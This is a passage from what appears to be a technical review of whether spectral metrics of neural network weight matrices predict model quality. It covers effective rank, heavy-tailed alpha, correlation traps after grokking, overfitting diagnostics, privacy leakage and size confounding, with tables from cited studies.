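| 28 million | −0.610 | −0.225 |
| 40 million | −0.707 | −0.256 |
| 75 million | −0.620 | −0.483 |

The unadjusted correlations are strong even among models of the same size, so size can't explain the whole relation. Someone who knew nothing about how these models were trained would have done fairly well by picking the one with the highest effective rank.

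The adjusted correlation also tends to strengthen with model size, and it is statistically significant at 75 million parameters. The team suggests that their small models were more often trained with batches larger than they could use well, in which case effective rank stays high while loss gets worse. If that is right, the metric could work better on large models than this study implies. But each size has only 18 observations and four or five controls, and one significant result among six sizes is weak evidence. It is unclear from these models whether the trend continues at billions of parameters.

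The study also provides little evidence about the heavy-tail theory. It measured effective rank and three other geometric scores (the average similarity between tokens' vectors and two measures of how evenly they spread), but not the tail exponent, and it did not examine the weight matrices of earlier layers, over which alpha-hat averages.

### How training settings move the rank

The settings that change effective rank also change loss, but not in the same pattern.

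| Setting increased | Effective rank | Loss on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size, 32 to 512 | Rises, especially in small models | Falls, then rises |
| Weight decay, 0.01 to 0.5 | Rises | Worse in the smallest models; larger ones gain from moderately more |
| Learning rate | Changes little | Changes a lot, in a direction that depends on size |
| Final learning rate, 0 to 10% of the peak | Higher at 10% | Rises |
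| Training tokens, 8 to 128 billion | Rises | Falls |

Kulkarni and colleagues offer a plausible explanation of how batch size affects the spectrum. In a small batch, a few very common tokens dominate the gradient, which training uses to update each weight. Repeated updates then push many rows of the unembedding matrix in similar directions, which concentrates the spectrum. A large batch weakens this effect by averaging over more tokens. But past a certain size, larger batches stop helping the model learn, so effective rank keeps rising while loss gets worse.

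Batch size is a confounder here, meaning that it influences both the metric and the outcome. Take five invented models that differ only in batch size:

| Batch size | Effective rank | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 50% | 5.10 |
| 64 | 60% | 4.98 |
| 128 | 68% | 4.90 |
| 256 | 74% | 4.95 |
| 512 | 78% | 5.05 |

The rank correlation is −1 for the three smallest batch sizes, +1 for the three largest, and −0.3 for all five. A researcher could report any of these values, depending on which batch sizes they tried. A collection of downloaded models has the same problem.

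The result for training tokens has its own confounder, batch size. The team raised it from 32 to 512 as the token budget grew from 8 to 128 billion, to keep runs from becoming too long. Larger batches raise effective rank by themselves, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the increase came from the extra text.

Architecture also affects effective rank. The paper tests weight tying, in which a model uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to score the next token.

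| Parameters | Effective rank, untied | Effective rank, tied | Loss, untied | Loss, tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 48.65% | 56.15% | 6.68 | 6.78 |
| 28 million | 74.40% | 80.95% | 4.97 | 5.00 |
| 75 million | 84.60% | 87.57% | 4.62 | 4.59 |

Tying raised effective rank at all three sizes but lowered loss only at the largest. Choosing the design with the higher effective rank would therefore have been wrong at two of the three sizes. The differences in loss are small, but so are those between many architectures that researchers want to compare. Changing the activation function (the nonlinear step inside each layer) gave a similar result at 28 million parameters, where the variant with the highest effective rank also had the highest loss.

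### The same setting can raise one rank and lower another

Weight decay raises the effective rank of the unembedding matrix in these small models, but it can lower rank in the attention layers of larger ones. Han and colleagues tracked the rank of two products of attention matrices in billion-parameter models, the query-key product and the value-projection product. The latter determines what information the model copies from the tokens it attends to. At the usual weight decay of 0.1, both products were nearly full rank. Raising it to 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product but left the value-projection product close to full rank.

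There is a mathematical reason to expect the rank of such products to fall. Suppose a matrix W is the product AB, and weight decay penalises the squared Frobenius norms of A and B. Over all the ways to split W into two factors,

minimum of ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) = s₁ + s₂ + … + s_M

so decay on the factors acts like a penalty on the sum of the singular values of the product. For the single number 4, the factors 2 and 2 give a penalty of 4, and the factors 4 and 1 give 8.5. A penalty on the sum tends to drive small singular values towards zero. An unembedding matrix stands alone, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

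In one set of models, a weight decay of 1.0 gave the best reasoning after fine-tuning, so low rank was not a bad sign in these attention layers. Higher rank is therefore not always better for a model's matrices, and averaging ranks over different kinds of matrix could hide changes in opposite directions.

The data and the optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates) also affect spectra. In *Logic Before Language* (2026), models that first trained on formal logical derivations generally began language training with a lower stable rank in the attention weights than models that skipped that stage. The optimizer Muon spreads each update evenly over all directions of a weight matrix, but *NuMuon* (2026) shows that the trained weights still develop a pronounced low-rank structure. Spectra even reflect a model's ancestry. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026)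 used them to help sort more than 110 pairs of open-weight models into unrelated models, members of one series, and descendants of one base model.

### Why small Pythia models got worse

The belief that a low effective rank harms language models comes largely from the Pythia models. Some of the smaller ones reached their lowest loss and then got worse with further training, which researchers call saturation. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, found that the 160-million-parameter model answered 73.4% of a set of science questions correctly at its last checkpoint and 79.6% at its best. Loss rose even on text sampled from the training corpus, so ordinary overfitting can't explain the decline.

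Godey and colleagues blamed the unembedding matrix. Because it acts on an internal state with d dimensions, the scores for the next token can vary in at most d independent ways, however large the vocabulary. To test whether this limit matters, they froze several pretrained models and trained new output matrices of limited rank on top of them. Performance fell noticeably once the rank was below about 1,000, regardless of model size.

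In the small models, the singular values of the unembedding matrix gradually became almost equal. Then one suddenly grew much larger than the rest, and loss rose at roughly the same point. Wilson and colleagues saw a similar evening-out in larger Pythia models as their loss fell, but in the small models it ended in a collapse. Effective rank was therefore close to its maximum shortly before the collapse, and a user who took a rising value as a sign that training was going well would have had no warning.

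*Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) examined the other layers of five Pythia models, comparing each layer's outputs during training with its outputs at the end. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, after 20% of training, most layers already behaved much as they would at the end. Layers in the small models took longer to settle, and their effective rank kept falling. The team labelled each layer by whether it settled early and whether its effective rank was high. The correlation between these labels fell from 1.00 in the smallest model to 0.73 in the largest for attention layers, and from 0.63 to 0.11 for MLP layers, which process each token separately. These results concern how soon a layer settles, not how well the model predicts text, and the team calls the relation purely correlational.

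The decline is unlikely to be an accident of one random seed. *PolyPythias* (2025) added nine runs with new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and found highly consistent training dynamics. But all the runs used the same recipe, so they can't show whether small models in general get worse or only models trained this way.

Kulkarni and colleagues tested that with a 14-million-parameter model that matched the smallest Pythia model, except that it computed attention and the MLP step one after the other instead of in parallel. Pythia-14M lost performance near the end of training as its effective rank dropped sharply. The matched model showed neither change. A third run, with 8 billion tokens and batches of 32, ended with a much lower effective rank but no rise in loss. It lasted about 122,000 updates, close to Pythia's 143,000, but saw far less text.

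The matched run shows that a small model can train for a very long time without getting worse. The third run shows that a low effective rank does not by itself cause a decline. Kulkarni and colleagues also claim that a decline does not require a low rank, but they can't establish this because neither of their own runs declined. Godey and colleagues may have found a decline without a low rank, since they describe rising loss in models up to 410 million parameters but spectral collapse only in smaller ones.

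The speed at which effective rank falls might matter more than its level. Effective rank fell abruptly in Pythia-14M and gradually in the run that kept its performance. Pythia-14M also had a much larger spectral norm than the new models. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that the parallel design is responsible, but they compared only a few runs and did not isolate the cause. Every model in their main set has fewer than 1,000 dimensions, the range in which Godey and colleagues found that the output matrix limits performance, so the value of effective rank could be different in wider models.

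### Changing the spectrum on purpose

All of this evidence is observational, because the researchers changed a training setting and measured how the spectrum changed. A more direct test is to change the spectrum and see whether the loss changes too. Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) came close to this in *Spectral Weight Decay* by replacing ordinary weight decay with a version that concentrates the spectrum.

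Ordinary weight decay multiplies every singular value by the same number slightly below 1. Spectral weight decay subtracts the same amount from every singular value, so small ones shrink by a larger proportion. The table shows an exaggerated step on a matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1.

| | Singular values | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 3.36 |
| Ordinary decay, halving each value | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 3.36 |
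| Spectral decay, subtracting 0.5 | 3.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.93 |

Ordinary weight decay has no direct effect on the effective rank of a single matrix, so the changes that Kulkarni and colleagues saw must have come from how it interacts with the gradient updates.

In a 257-million-parameter model, spectral weight decay cut the average effective rank by a factor of 2.17 and raised validation loss by 1.10%. For a loss of 3, that is an increase of 0.033, or about 3.4% in perplexity. The direction of the change is consistent with the view that higher rank is better, but the effect is small for such a large change in the spectrum. Effective rank is therefore a poor way to estimate loss, unless the models being compared differ in rank for reasons that also affect quality.

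The average leaves out the unembedding matrix. The penalty hardly changed that matrix's rank, and reducing the rank after training badly damaged the model. The experiment therefore doesn't test Godey and colleagues' explanation for Pythia, which concerns the unembedding matrix.

The loss also depended on how a model reached a given rank. In a 124-million-parameter model, Andriianov and colleagues compared a fast approximation of the penalty with an exact version. Effective rank followed almost the same path in both runs, but the exact version ended with a higher loss. Applying the penalty during a short fine-tuning stage raised the loss much more, at the same effective rank, than applying it throughout pretraining. The loss rose steeply as the rank fell with the Muon optimizer, and less steeply with Lion and with Adam, the most common optimizer.

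Effective rank is useful here as a measure of how far a matrix can shrink, but that is different from how well the model predicts text. In one of the penalised models, cutting the matrices to their effective rank preserved quality, and cutting them further sharply reduced it. For a 500-million-parameter model, spectral weight decay allowed 1.89-fold compression with at most a 4% increase in loss, compared with 1.14-fold for ordinary decay.

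Spectral decay helped when many of the training labels were wrong. Andriianov and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits after replacing 60% of the labels at random. Accuracy on correctly labelled test images was 63.6% with spectral decay and 45.8% with ordinary decay. With 10% of the labels replaced, the two accuracies differed by about one percentage point. They suggest that a lower rank leaves the network less room to memorise wrong labels. If so, the best rank depends on the quality of the training data, which a spectrum alone doesn't show.

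### Training with low-rank methods

Low-rank pretraining saves memory by restricting the weights or their updates to fewer directions, which changes spectra more drastically. *Beyond Perplexity* (Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compared five such methods with ordinary full-rank training in models of 60, 130 and 350 million parameters. The table gives perplexity on web text after training.

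| Method | What it restricts | 60 million | 130 million | 350 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-rank | Nothing | 34.12 | 25.09 | 19.43 |
| GaLore | Each weight update | 34.91 | 25.62 | 19.87 |
| Fira | The optimizer's stored statistics | 31.13 | 23.18 | 17.40 |
| CoLA | The weights, as two thin matrices with a nonlinear step between | 33.47 | 25.79 | 19.58 |
| SLTrain | The weights, as a sparse matrix plus a low-rank one | 35.71 | 26.48 | 20.64 |
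| ReLoRA | Successive additions to the weights | 42.76 | 35.88 | 29.99 |

At 350 million parameters, full-rank training produced the highest values of every rank metric, yet Fira had the lowest perplexity. GaLore came close to full-rank training in effective and stable rank, but its perplexity was slightly worse than CoLA's. ReLoRA kept a higher effective and stable rank than CoLA and SLTrain but did far worse than both. Choosing by rank would have missed the best method and favored ReLoRA over two better ones. These methods change much more than the spectrum, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rank, but a researcher with several new designs would make this kind of comparison.

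Shivagunde and colleagues also tested the models on 11 benchmark tasks. CoLA was never best on perplexity, but it led in several benchmark categories at the two larger sizes. The researchers then predicted the average benchmark score of each of 90 checkpoints from loss, from eight geometric and spectral features, or from both. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores when the predictor was fitted without one model size or one training method and then tested on the one left out.

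| Predictor | One size left out | One method left out |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.873 | 0.864 |
| Eight features | 0.498 | 0.431 |
| Loss and features | 0.913 | 0.895 |

On their own, the features did much worse than loss, and they added a little when combined with it. Even that gain is uncertain, because the team chose the eight features for having a consistent relation with benchmark scores in the same set of models. Each method also had only one training run per size, so the variation between runs can't be estimated. Some benchmark scores were barely above chance. For example, the 350-million-parameter full-rank model scored 26.1% on a logic test where guessing scores 25%.

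The three strongest of the eight features don't come from spectra. One measures how much loss rises on a straight path between successive checkpoints, and the other two compare a model's internal activity with that of the full-rank model. Three more describe how the weights change between checkpoints, which a user who downloads only a finished model can't calculate. The remaining two are the stable rank of the weights and a count of singular values above 0.1, and neither correlated with benchmark scores more strongly than 0.37 at any size. The effective rank of the trained weights is not among the eight.

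## The view that spectra detect particular training faults

A spectral metric that ranks models poorly could still be good at detecting a specific fault. This claim is more modest than the others and easier to defend, because the fault only has to change the spectrum in a way that ordinary differences in size and training settings do not. Researchers have looked for spectral signs of wrong training labels, overfitting and leaks of private training data. Others use spectra within a single model to decide which layers to train faster or compress more.

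### Wrong training labels

The clearest positive result concerns mislabelled data. In *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, Loftus (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. He replaced a share of the training labels with random ones, from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, and trained three networks at each noise level. The test labels were always correct. He then measured alpha for the 512 by 256 weight matrix of one middle layer.

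Loftus tested how well alpha predicts test accuracy by fitting a straight line to 20 noise levels, predicting the accuracy at the one he had left out, and repeating this for every level. The leave-one-out R² is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average. In a second experiment, he trained networks on correct labels with 180 combinations of width, depth, learning rate and weight decay. The table gives the leave-one-out R² for both experiments.

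| Metric | 21 noise levels | 180 settings, correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, one layer | 0.984 | 0.167 |
| Effective rank, same layer | 0.750 | 0.094 |
| Frobenius norm, best single layer | 0.149 | not given |
| Norm of all the weights together | 0.044 | 0.219 |
| Sum of the layers' Frobenius norms | 0.036 | 0.204 |
| Largest spectral norm | below 0 | 0.103 |

Alpha predicted accuracy almost perfectly when only the labels varied. When only the training settings varied, no metric did well, and alpha did slightly worse than the plain norm of the weights.

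Part of this contrast comes from the range of accuracies, which ran from about 10% to 98% in the noise experiment but only from 91.1% to 98.6% in the other. R² compares the size of the errors with the spread of the outcomes, so typical errors of 2 points give an R² of 0.99 if accuracies have a standard deviation of 25 points, but zero if the standard deviation is only 2 points. Narrow networks may also have made alpha less reliable, because Loftus fitted it to the largest tenth of the eigenvalues, which is only about six in a layer with 64 units. But he got the same negative result on CIFAR-10, where accuracies ran from 62.7% to 78.8%, so the small range of accuracies is not the whole explanation.

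Loftus's explanation is that a network needs to change its weights in only a few directions to separate ten classes of digits. Random labels have no common pattern, so the network has to memorize each image separately, which changes the weights in many directions. A few dominant directions make a heavier tail than many moderately strong ones. In the first layer of a network trained on correct labels, 33 of 512 eigenvalues were beyond the Marchenko-Pastur edge and alpha was 2.1. With fully random labels, 389 were beyond the edge and alpha was 3.5.

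This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Loftus calculated the edge from the variance of the untrained weights, so eigenvalues could also cross it because the weights had grown overall. If the explanation is right, memorizing should also raise effective rank. In one layer of a convolutional network, effective rank was indeed higher with random labels than with correct ones (93% of its maximum compared with 69%), but in the first layer of the digit network it was lower (47% compared with 61%).

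An alpha of 3.5 is also inside the range that Martin and Hinrichs consider healthy, but the network with that alpha classified only 9.9% of test digits correctly, so alpha alone doesn't reveal bad labels. Loftus's detector has to be calibrated by training the same kind of network at several known noise levels and fitting a line. He calibrated it with five levels of random noise and tested it on CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators. The estimate was off by 3 points when about 9% of the labels were wrong, and 9 points too low when about 40% were wrong. Loftus attributes this to people confusing similar classes, such as cats and dogs, while his calibration noise was spread evenly over all classes.

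Anyone who can calibrate the detector already has the training data and the recipe, and could instead check a few hundred labels by hand, which would also show what kind of mistakes the annotators make. The detector may still be convenient for a team that trains the same network on many batches of data, but it is much less useful for judging a downloaded model.

Loftus varied the noise and the training settings in separate experiments, so it is unclear whether alpha could still be used to detect bad labels if both changed at once. He suggests measuring the layer that compresses its input most while keeping at least about 50 eigenvalues, but he inferred this rule from the layers that had predicted best, so it needs testing on other networks. In ResNet-18, the best predictor was the effective rank of a middle layer, not alpha. The comparison across architectures used only six noise levels,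 so some combination of layer and metric could easily fit well by chance.

### Collapse after grokking

Some networks fit their training data early, do badly on new examples for a long time, and then improve abruptly. Researchers call this grokking. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) continued training well past this point and found that test accuracy could fall again while training accuracy stayed almost perfect. They call this decline anti-grokking. This evidence again comes from a proponent of the heavy-tail theory, Martin.

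The collapse is a good test for a data-free metric because accuracy alone can't distinguish it from the period before grokking, when the network also does well on its training data and badly on new data. Prakash and Martin separate the two periods by counting "correlation traps". To find the traps in a layer, they randomly shuffle the entries of its weight matrix and compute the spectrum. Shuffling destroys any relation between rows and columns, so the eigenvalues should follow the Marchenko-Pastur law. A trap is an eigenvalue that still lies clearly beyond the law's upper edge, after allowing for the small random fluctuation expected in a finite matrix.

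An outlier can remain after shuffling if a few weights are extremely large. In the 1024 by 256 matrix with variance 1, the upper edge is 2.25. A single weight of 40 acts like a signal of strength 40 along one direction and produces an eigenvalue of about 2.97, wherever the shuffle puts it. A trap count therefore depends only on the weight values, not on how the network has arranged them. This makes it a test for extreme weights, which is very different from alpha.

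The first paper studied a three-layer network that learned to recognize digits from only 1,000 images, over as many as 10 million updates, and a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo a fixed number, as on a clock face. *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) added an eight-layer GPT-2-style model that learned to combine pairs of made-up facts. All three networks showed the same pattern. The table gives averages over checkpoints for the addition network and for a repeat of the digit experiment with different starting weights.

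| | Before grokking | After grokking | During the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: test accuracy | 49% | 89% | 62% |
| Digits: traps per matrix | 0 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Digits: norm of all weights | 17.5 | 16.8 | 27.6 |
| Addition: test accuracy | 40% | 97% | 68% |
| Addition: traps per matrix | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

Traps distinguish the collapse from the period before grokking, but in the digit network the ordinary weight norm does too. On average, the norm stayed nearly level and then rose by about 65% during the collapse. Prakash and Martin say that the norm does not distinguish the phases by itself. It did vary a lot between checkpoints, and it has no natural threshold, whereas random matrix theory gives one for traps. Still, the advantage of traps over the norm is smaller than the papers suggest.

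Traps appeared at about the time test accuracy began to fall. In the digit network, a checkpoint from just before the collapse already had one large outlier. In the GPT-2-style model, the trap count rose above zero around the time test loss began to rise from its minimum. A separate check of the digit network found an average of 2.3 traps across its three matrices during the good period and 34.0 during the collapse. A few traps may therefore appear early, but it is unclear how much warning they give. Neither paper tests a rule for stopping training when traps appear, and such a rule might also stop some healthy runs.

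Alpha was a weaker signal. In the digit network, its average over two layers fell from 4.0 before grokking to 2.9 near the best point and 1.1 after the collapse. Prakash and Martin say alpha is about 2 at the best point, as the theory predicts, but their table gives 2.9. They also call alpha an early warning, yet report that it dropped below 2 just after accuracy fell. In the addition network, alpha instead rose during the collapse, so a user who didn't know the network's history could not tell which direction was bad.

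The evidence that traps do harm is better than the evidence for most spectral metrics, because Prakash and Martin removed traps and measured the effect. They took a collapsed digit network with 50.3% test accuracy and trained it for another 3,000 passes over the data. Its accuracy ended at 50.8% with ordinary training, 58.9% when they repeatedly reduced its largest weights, and 64.5% when they repeatedly removed the traps. Removing traps therefore helped more than a matched change to the largest weights, although the network remained far below the best accuracy such networks reach.

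The cause of the traps is less certain. The first paper described them as a large shift in the average weight. In the second, subtracting each layer's average reduced the number of traps only from 38.2 to 36.4, so a shift in the average explains little. Setting as many of the largest weights to zero as there were traps reduced the number to 22.8. Extreme weights therefore account for a good part of the traps, and perhaps more than this drop suggests, since other large weights remained. Kurtosis, a measure of how extreme the values in a list are, tracked the collapse in the GPT-2-style model but not in the addition network.

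Not all traps are harmful. Prakash and Martin found that removing some increased test error and removing others had no effect. To find the influential traps without test data, they fed random inputs to the network and measured how much its outputs changed when they removed each trap. The rank correlation between this change and the change in test error was 0.85 for the digit network, 0.90 for addition and 0.71 for the GPT-2-style model. The method identifies the most influential traps, but determining whether removing one would help or hurt still requires labelled data.

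Prakash and Martin also found many traps in gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight language models from OpenAI. They didn't measure whether these traps affect the models' performance, and they warn against using trap counts as general scores of quality or overfitting. A trap in a downloaded model is a reason to test that layer more closely. Finding no traps is weaker evidence, since they don't claim that all overfitting produces traps.

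### Overfitting in larger language models

Language models much closer to ordinary practice can also overfit when developers have too little text and reuse it many times. *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio* (Shehper and Vaswani, 2026) studied this with ten training runs of 3-billion-parameter models. Its metric, the log-alignment ratio (LAR), is only partly spectral because it uses a layer's inputs as well as its weights. Those inputs are available during training, so LAR needs no held-out text.

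For a matrix with n input dimensions, let pᵢ be the share of the summed squared singular values that belongs to direction i. Let qᵢ be the share of the inputs' total squared length that lies along the same direction. Then

LAR = 1 + ½ · logₙ(Σ pᵢqᵢ)

The ratio is high when the inputs lie mostly along the directions that the matrix amplifies most. If n is 4,096 and both the weights and the inputs are spread evenly over all the directions, the sum is 1/4,096 and LAR is 0.5. If both are instead spread evenly over the same 64 directions, the sum is 1/64 and LAR is 0.75.

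Shehper and Vaswani trained five models with Adam and five with Muon, each on 2 billion tokens drawn from a collection of between 200 million and 100 billion tokens. Training on the smallest collection took about ten passes through it. The LAR of the unembedding matrix started at about 0.5, rose to nearly 0.7 and then declined. It declined faster in models that overfitted, meaning that their held-out loss began to rise. The table shows how much LAR fell between steps 5,000 and 6,000 of 10,000.

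| Tokens in the collection | Adam | Overfitted? | Muon | Overfitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 0.0022 | No | 0.0033 | No |
| 1.6 billion | 0.0017 | No | 0.0037 | No |
| 800 million | 0.0022 | No | 0.0060 | Yes |
| 400 million | 0.0038 | Yes | 0.0124 | Yes |
| 200 million | 0.0116 | Yes | 0.0179 | Yes |

Within each optimizer, the models that overfitted had the fastest declines. A single threshold would barely work for both optimizers, because the slowest decline among overfitted models was 0.0038, under Adam, and the fastest among the others was 0.0037, under Muon. The difference in LAR between a model and the 100-billion-token run closely followed the generalization gap, but a developer with only 200 million tokens has no such run to compare with. Shehper and Vaswani suggest watching for an accelerating decline instead, and leave testing this to later work.

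LAR also didn't reflect an ordinary difference in quality. When Shehper and Vaswani kept the learning rate constant after its initial rise instead of gradually lowering it, the final loss was 1.80 rather than 1.75, but LAR barely changed. A metric that detects only overfitting would behave this way. Weight tying lowered LAR's peak to about 0.56, so LAR values aren't comparable between architectures either.

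The purely spectral metrics did worse. The stable rank of the unembedding matrix was roughly 15 to 20 in all the runs and didn't separate the models that overfitted from the others. Effective rank separated them under Muon, but only slightly under Adam. The formula for LAR suggests that this is because, under Adam, overfitting changed the inputs to the unembedding matrix, and weight spectra don't include those inputs. The share of the largest singular value grew in all five Adam runs. Under Muon, overfitting changed the weights as well. Shehper and Vaswani don't know why the results differ between optimizers, especially since Adam updated the unembedding matrix in both sets of runs. Part of the reason may be that the Muon runs used weight decay and the Adam runs did not.

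The sign of the effect also varies. Under Muon, the spectrum of the unembedding matrix became more even as the models overfitted, but in the 108 small models of Kulkarni and colleagues, a more even spectrum went with lower loss, at least before adjusting for training settings. A user who saw effective rank rise would need to know whether the model was short of data before judging whether the rise was a good sign.

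### Leaks of training data

A model can also be faulty because it reveals its training data. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record, such as a patient's, was in the training set. Testing a model against the best attacks takes a lot of computation because it requires training dozens of similar models for comparison. Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, asked whether spectral metrics could identify vulnerable models with less computation. They trained 44 small networks on CIFAR-10 and 44 on Volkert, a dataset of numerical tables, and attacked them all.

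Stable rank had a rank correlation with the attack's overall success of 0.87 on CIFAR-10 and 0.60 on Volkert. The generalization gap, the usual easy-to-compute indicator, had correlations of 0.68 and 0.54. But the networks differed in depth and width, and Preen and Smith think that stable rank mostly reflected their size. Networks with higher stable rank also tended to have better test accuracy, even though they were more vulnerable to the attack.

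Auditors care more about attacks that identify some records with very few false alarms, and stable rank was unreliable at predicting that risk. Preen and Smith used each metric to separate high-risk networks from the rest and scored it from 0 to 1, where random guessing scores 0.5. Stable rank scored 0.67 on CIFAR-10 but 0.29 on Volkert. Alpha scored 0.75 and 0.74, and higher-risk networks tended to have lower alphas. The generalization gap scored 0.47 and 0.79. Alpha's consistency is promising, but the evidence comes from small, simple networks and one kind of attack.

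### Using spectra to adjust individual layers

Comparing the layers of one network avoids some of the problems of comparing models, because the layers share the same data and training settings. If alpha shows which layers have learned less than others, a developer could train those layers faster. Zhou, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Temperature Balancing, Layer-wise Weight Analysis, and Neural Network Training*, do this with a method called TempBalance. At the start of each pass through the data, they measure every layer's alpha and set its learning rate to

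ηᵢ = η · [s₁ + (s₂ − s₁)(αᵢ − α_min)/(α_max − α_min)]

where η is the overall learning rate, and s₁ and s₂ are the lowest and highest multiples allowed. With multiples of 0.5 and 1.5, layers with alphas of 2, 3 and 4 would get learning rates of 0.5η, η and 1.5η. Layers with alphas of 4, 6 and 8 would get exactly the same rates. The method therefore needs only the relative sizes of the alphas and avoids the question of which value is ideal.

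Zhou and colleagues tested the method on four datasets of small images. They report higher test accuracy than with standard training at a single learning rate, and in most cases higher than with a tuned penalty on the spectral norm. On CIFAR-100, the method also beat several other tuned optimizers and learning-rate schedules, averaged over five runs. Setting the rates by alpha worked better than setting them by the other layer metrics they tried, including the spectral norm, which suggests that alpha provides some useful information. The tests measured only the accuracy of image classifiers, so they don't show that the method would lower a language model's loss.

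The gain also doesn't prove that alpha measures a layer's quality, since evening out the layers might help for other reasons. *Balancing Learning Rates Across Layers* (2026) cites theoretical work in which simplified networks learn useful features quickly when all their layers learn at similar rates. A random or fixed assignment of rates with the same spread would be a useful control.

*AlphaPruning* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to pruning, which removes weights from a trained model to make it smaller. It removes more weights from layers with a high alpha than from layers with a low one, on the theory that the low-alpha layers have learned more. The simplest alternative is to remove the same share from every layer. The table shows the perplexity of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, after pruning 70% of its weights, with a column for each of three methods of choosing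 which weights to remove within a layer.

| How the pruning is divided between layers | Smallest weights | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 48,419 | 85.8 | 26.3 |
| By Frobenius norm | 30,136 | 59.8 | 25.0 |
| By spectral norm | 48,074 | 246.8 | 29.0 |

Lu and colleagues report that shape metrics did better than both norms in all their tests and that alpha did best. In their table, the choice of which weights to remove within a layer also matters far more than how the pruning is divided between layers. When it is divided equally, switching from Wanda to SparseGPT cuts perplexity by more than two thirds, whereas using the Frobenius norm to divide it improves SparseGPT's result by only about 5%. Removing the smallest weights in each layer ruins the model however the pruning is divided.

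In this case, a shape metric did improve loss compared with simple baselines, but the headline comparison is less useful in practice. With 80% of the weights removed, Lu and colleagues cut perplexity by 304 compared with OWL, an earlier method that distributes pruning according to unusually large activations. The model pruned with OWL must therefore have had a perplexity above 305, so the improvement was measured against a badly damaged model.

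## Whether a spectral metric adds anything to model size and measured loss

Anyone with a model's weights knows its parameter count and can usually measure its loss, so a spectral metric is worth computing only if it adds information to these two numbers. Supporters and critics of spectral metrics disagree first about size. Larger models tend to have lower loss, and their weight matrices have different dimensions, which change the spectrum even before training. A metric that responds only to size can therefore track quality closely. For example, parameter count alone would have passed the test on 51 pretrained language models.

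### Partial correlation

Partial correlation is the usual way to remove the effect of size. An analyst fits one straight line that predicts the metric from the logarithm of the parameter count, and another that predicts quality from it. The partial correlation is the correlation, across models, between the errors of the two lines. It is high if models with a high metric for their size also tend to be good for their size.

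Three ordinary correlations are enough to calculate it. With x for the metric, y for quality and z for log size,

r(xy, given z) = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose a metric has a correlation of 0.90 with quality and 0.95 with log size, and quality has a correlation of 0.93 with log size. If the metric and quality were related only through size, their correlation would be 0.95 × 0.93 = 0.8835. The actual correlation is 0.0165 higher, and dividing that difference by √((1 − 0.95²)(1 − 0.93²)), or 0.115, gives a partial correlation of 0.14. Despite its 0.90 correlation with quality, the metric accounts for only about 2% of the variation in quality that size leaves unexplained.

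That 0.14 is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.33 to 0.56 for 20 models. If the correlation between the metric and quality had been 0.87 instead of 0.90, the partial correlation would have been −0.12. When a metric and size are this closely related, a small set of models can't show whether the metric adds anything.

Fitting straight lines against log size can also fail to remove the effect of size. If the metric and quality both equalled the square of log size, size alone would determine both, yet the errors from the two lines would match and the partial correlation would be 1. Using ranks instead of raw values avoids this particular mistake. Comparing only models of nearly equal size is another option. It needs no assumption about the shape of the curve but leaves fewer comparisons.

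### A spectral score computed before training

*Neural Spectral Capacity* (Zhu, Zhao and Lu, 2026) shows how much of a spectral correlation can exist before a model has learned anything. The paper defines the capacity of a matrix with singular values sᵢ as Σ ln(1 + sᵢ²), which is twice the information that a noisy channel can carry if its amplification factors are those singular values. For example, the singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1 give a capacity of 5.83. A network's score is the sum of the capacities of its attention and feed-forward matrices, excluding the embeddings.

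Before training, the weights are random, so the Marchenko-Pastur law predicts the capacity from only a matrix's dimensions and the variance of its entries. Capacity depends on the dimensions even when the number of parameters is fixed. Under a common rule for choosing the initial variance, the capacity is about 1,161 for a 2000 by 2000 matrix and about 909 for a 4000 by 1000 matrix, though both have four million entries.

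Zhu and colleagues trained ten GPT-2-style designs on Wikipedia text and tracked their capacity, which rose throughout training in every model. At the end of training, capacity ranked the ten models perfectly by perplexity. But it ranked the final perplexities just as well before training, when it could reflect only the designs. So the perfect ranking doesn't show that training added information about quality to the spectrum. Zhu and colleagues attribute the perfect correlation to the small sample and to their choice of designs with very different sizes.

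They found the same thing when comparing 129 pruned versions of LLaMA-7B with 4.6 to 6.7 billion parameters. Capacities computed from the trained weights ranked the versions exactly as the formula for untrained matrices did, so the learned part of the spectrum made no difference to this ranking. A metric computed from trained weights should therefore have to do better than the same metric computed from a freshly initialised copy of each model.

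Their fairer test compares only pairs of designs whose parameter counts differ by less than 10%. The table gives Kendall's tau between each score and trained performance, first for all pairs and then for those of similar size.

| Family of designs | Capacity, all pairs | Parameters, all pairs | Capacity, similar size | Parameters, similar size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiBERT (text) | 0.695 | 0.485 | 0.505 | 0.082 |
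| GPT-2 (text) | 0.849 | 0.854 | 0.536 | 0.530 |
| AutoFormer-Tiny (images) | 0.610 | 0.466 | 0.503 | 0.322 |
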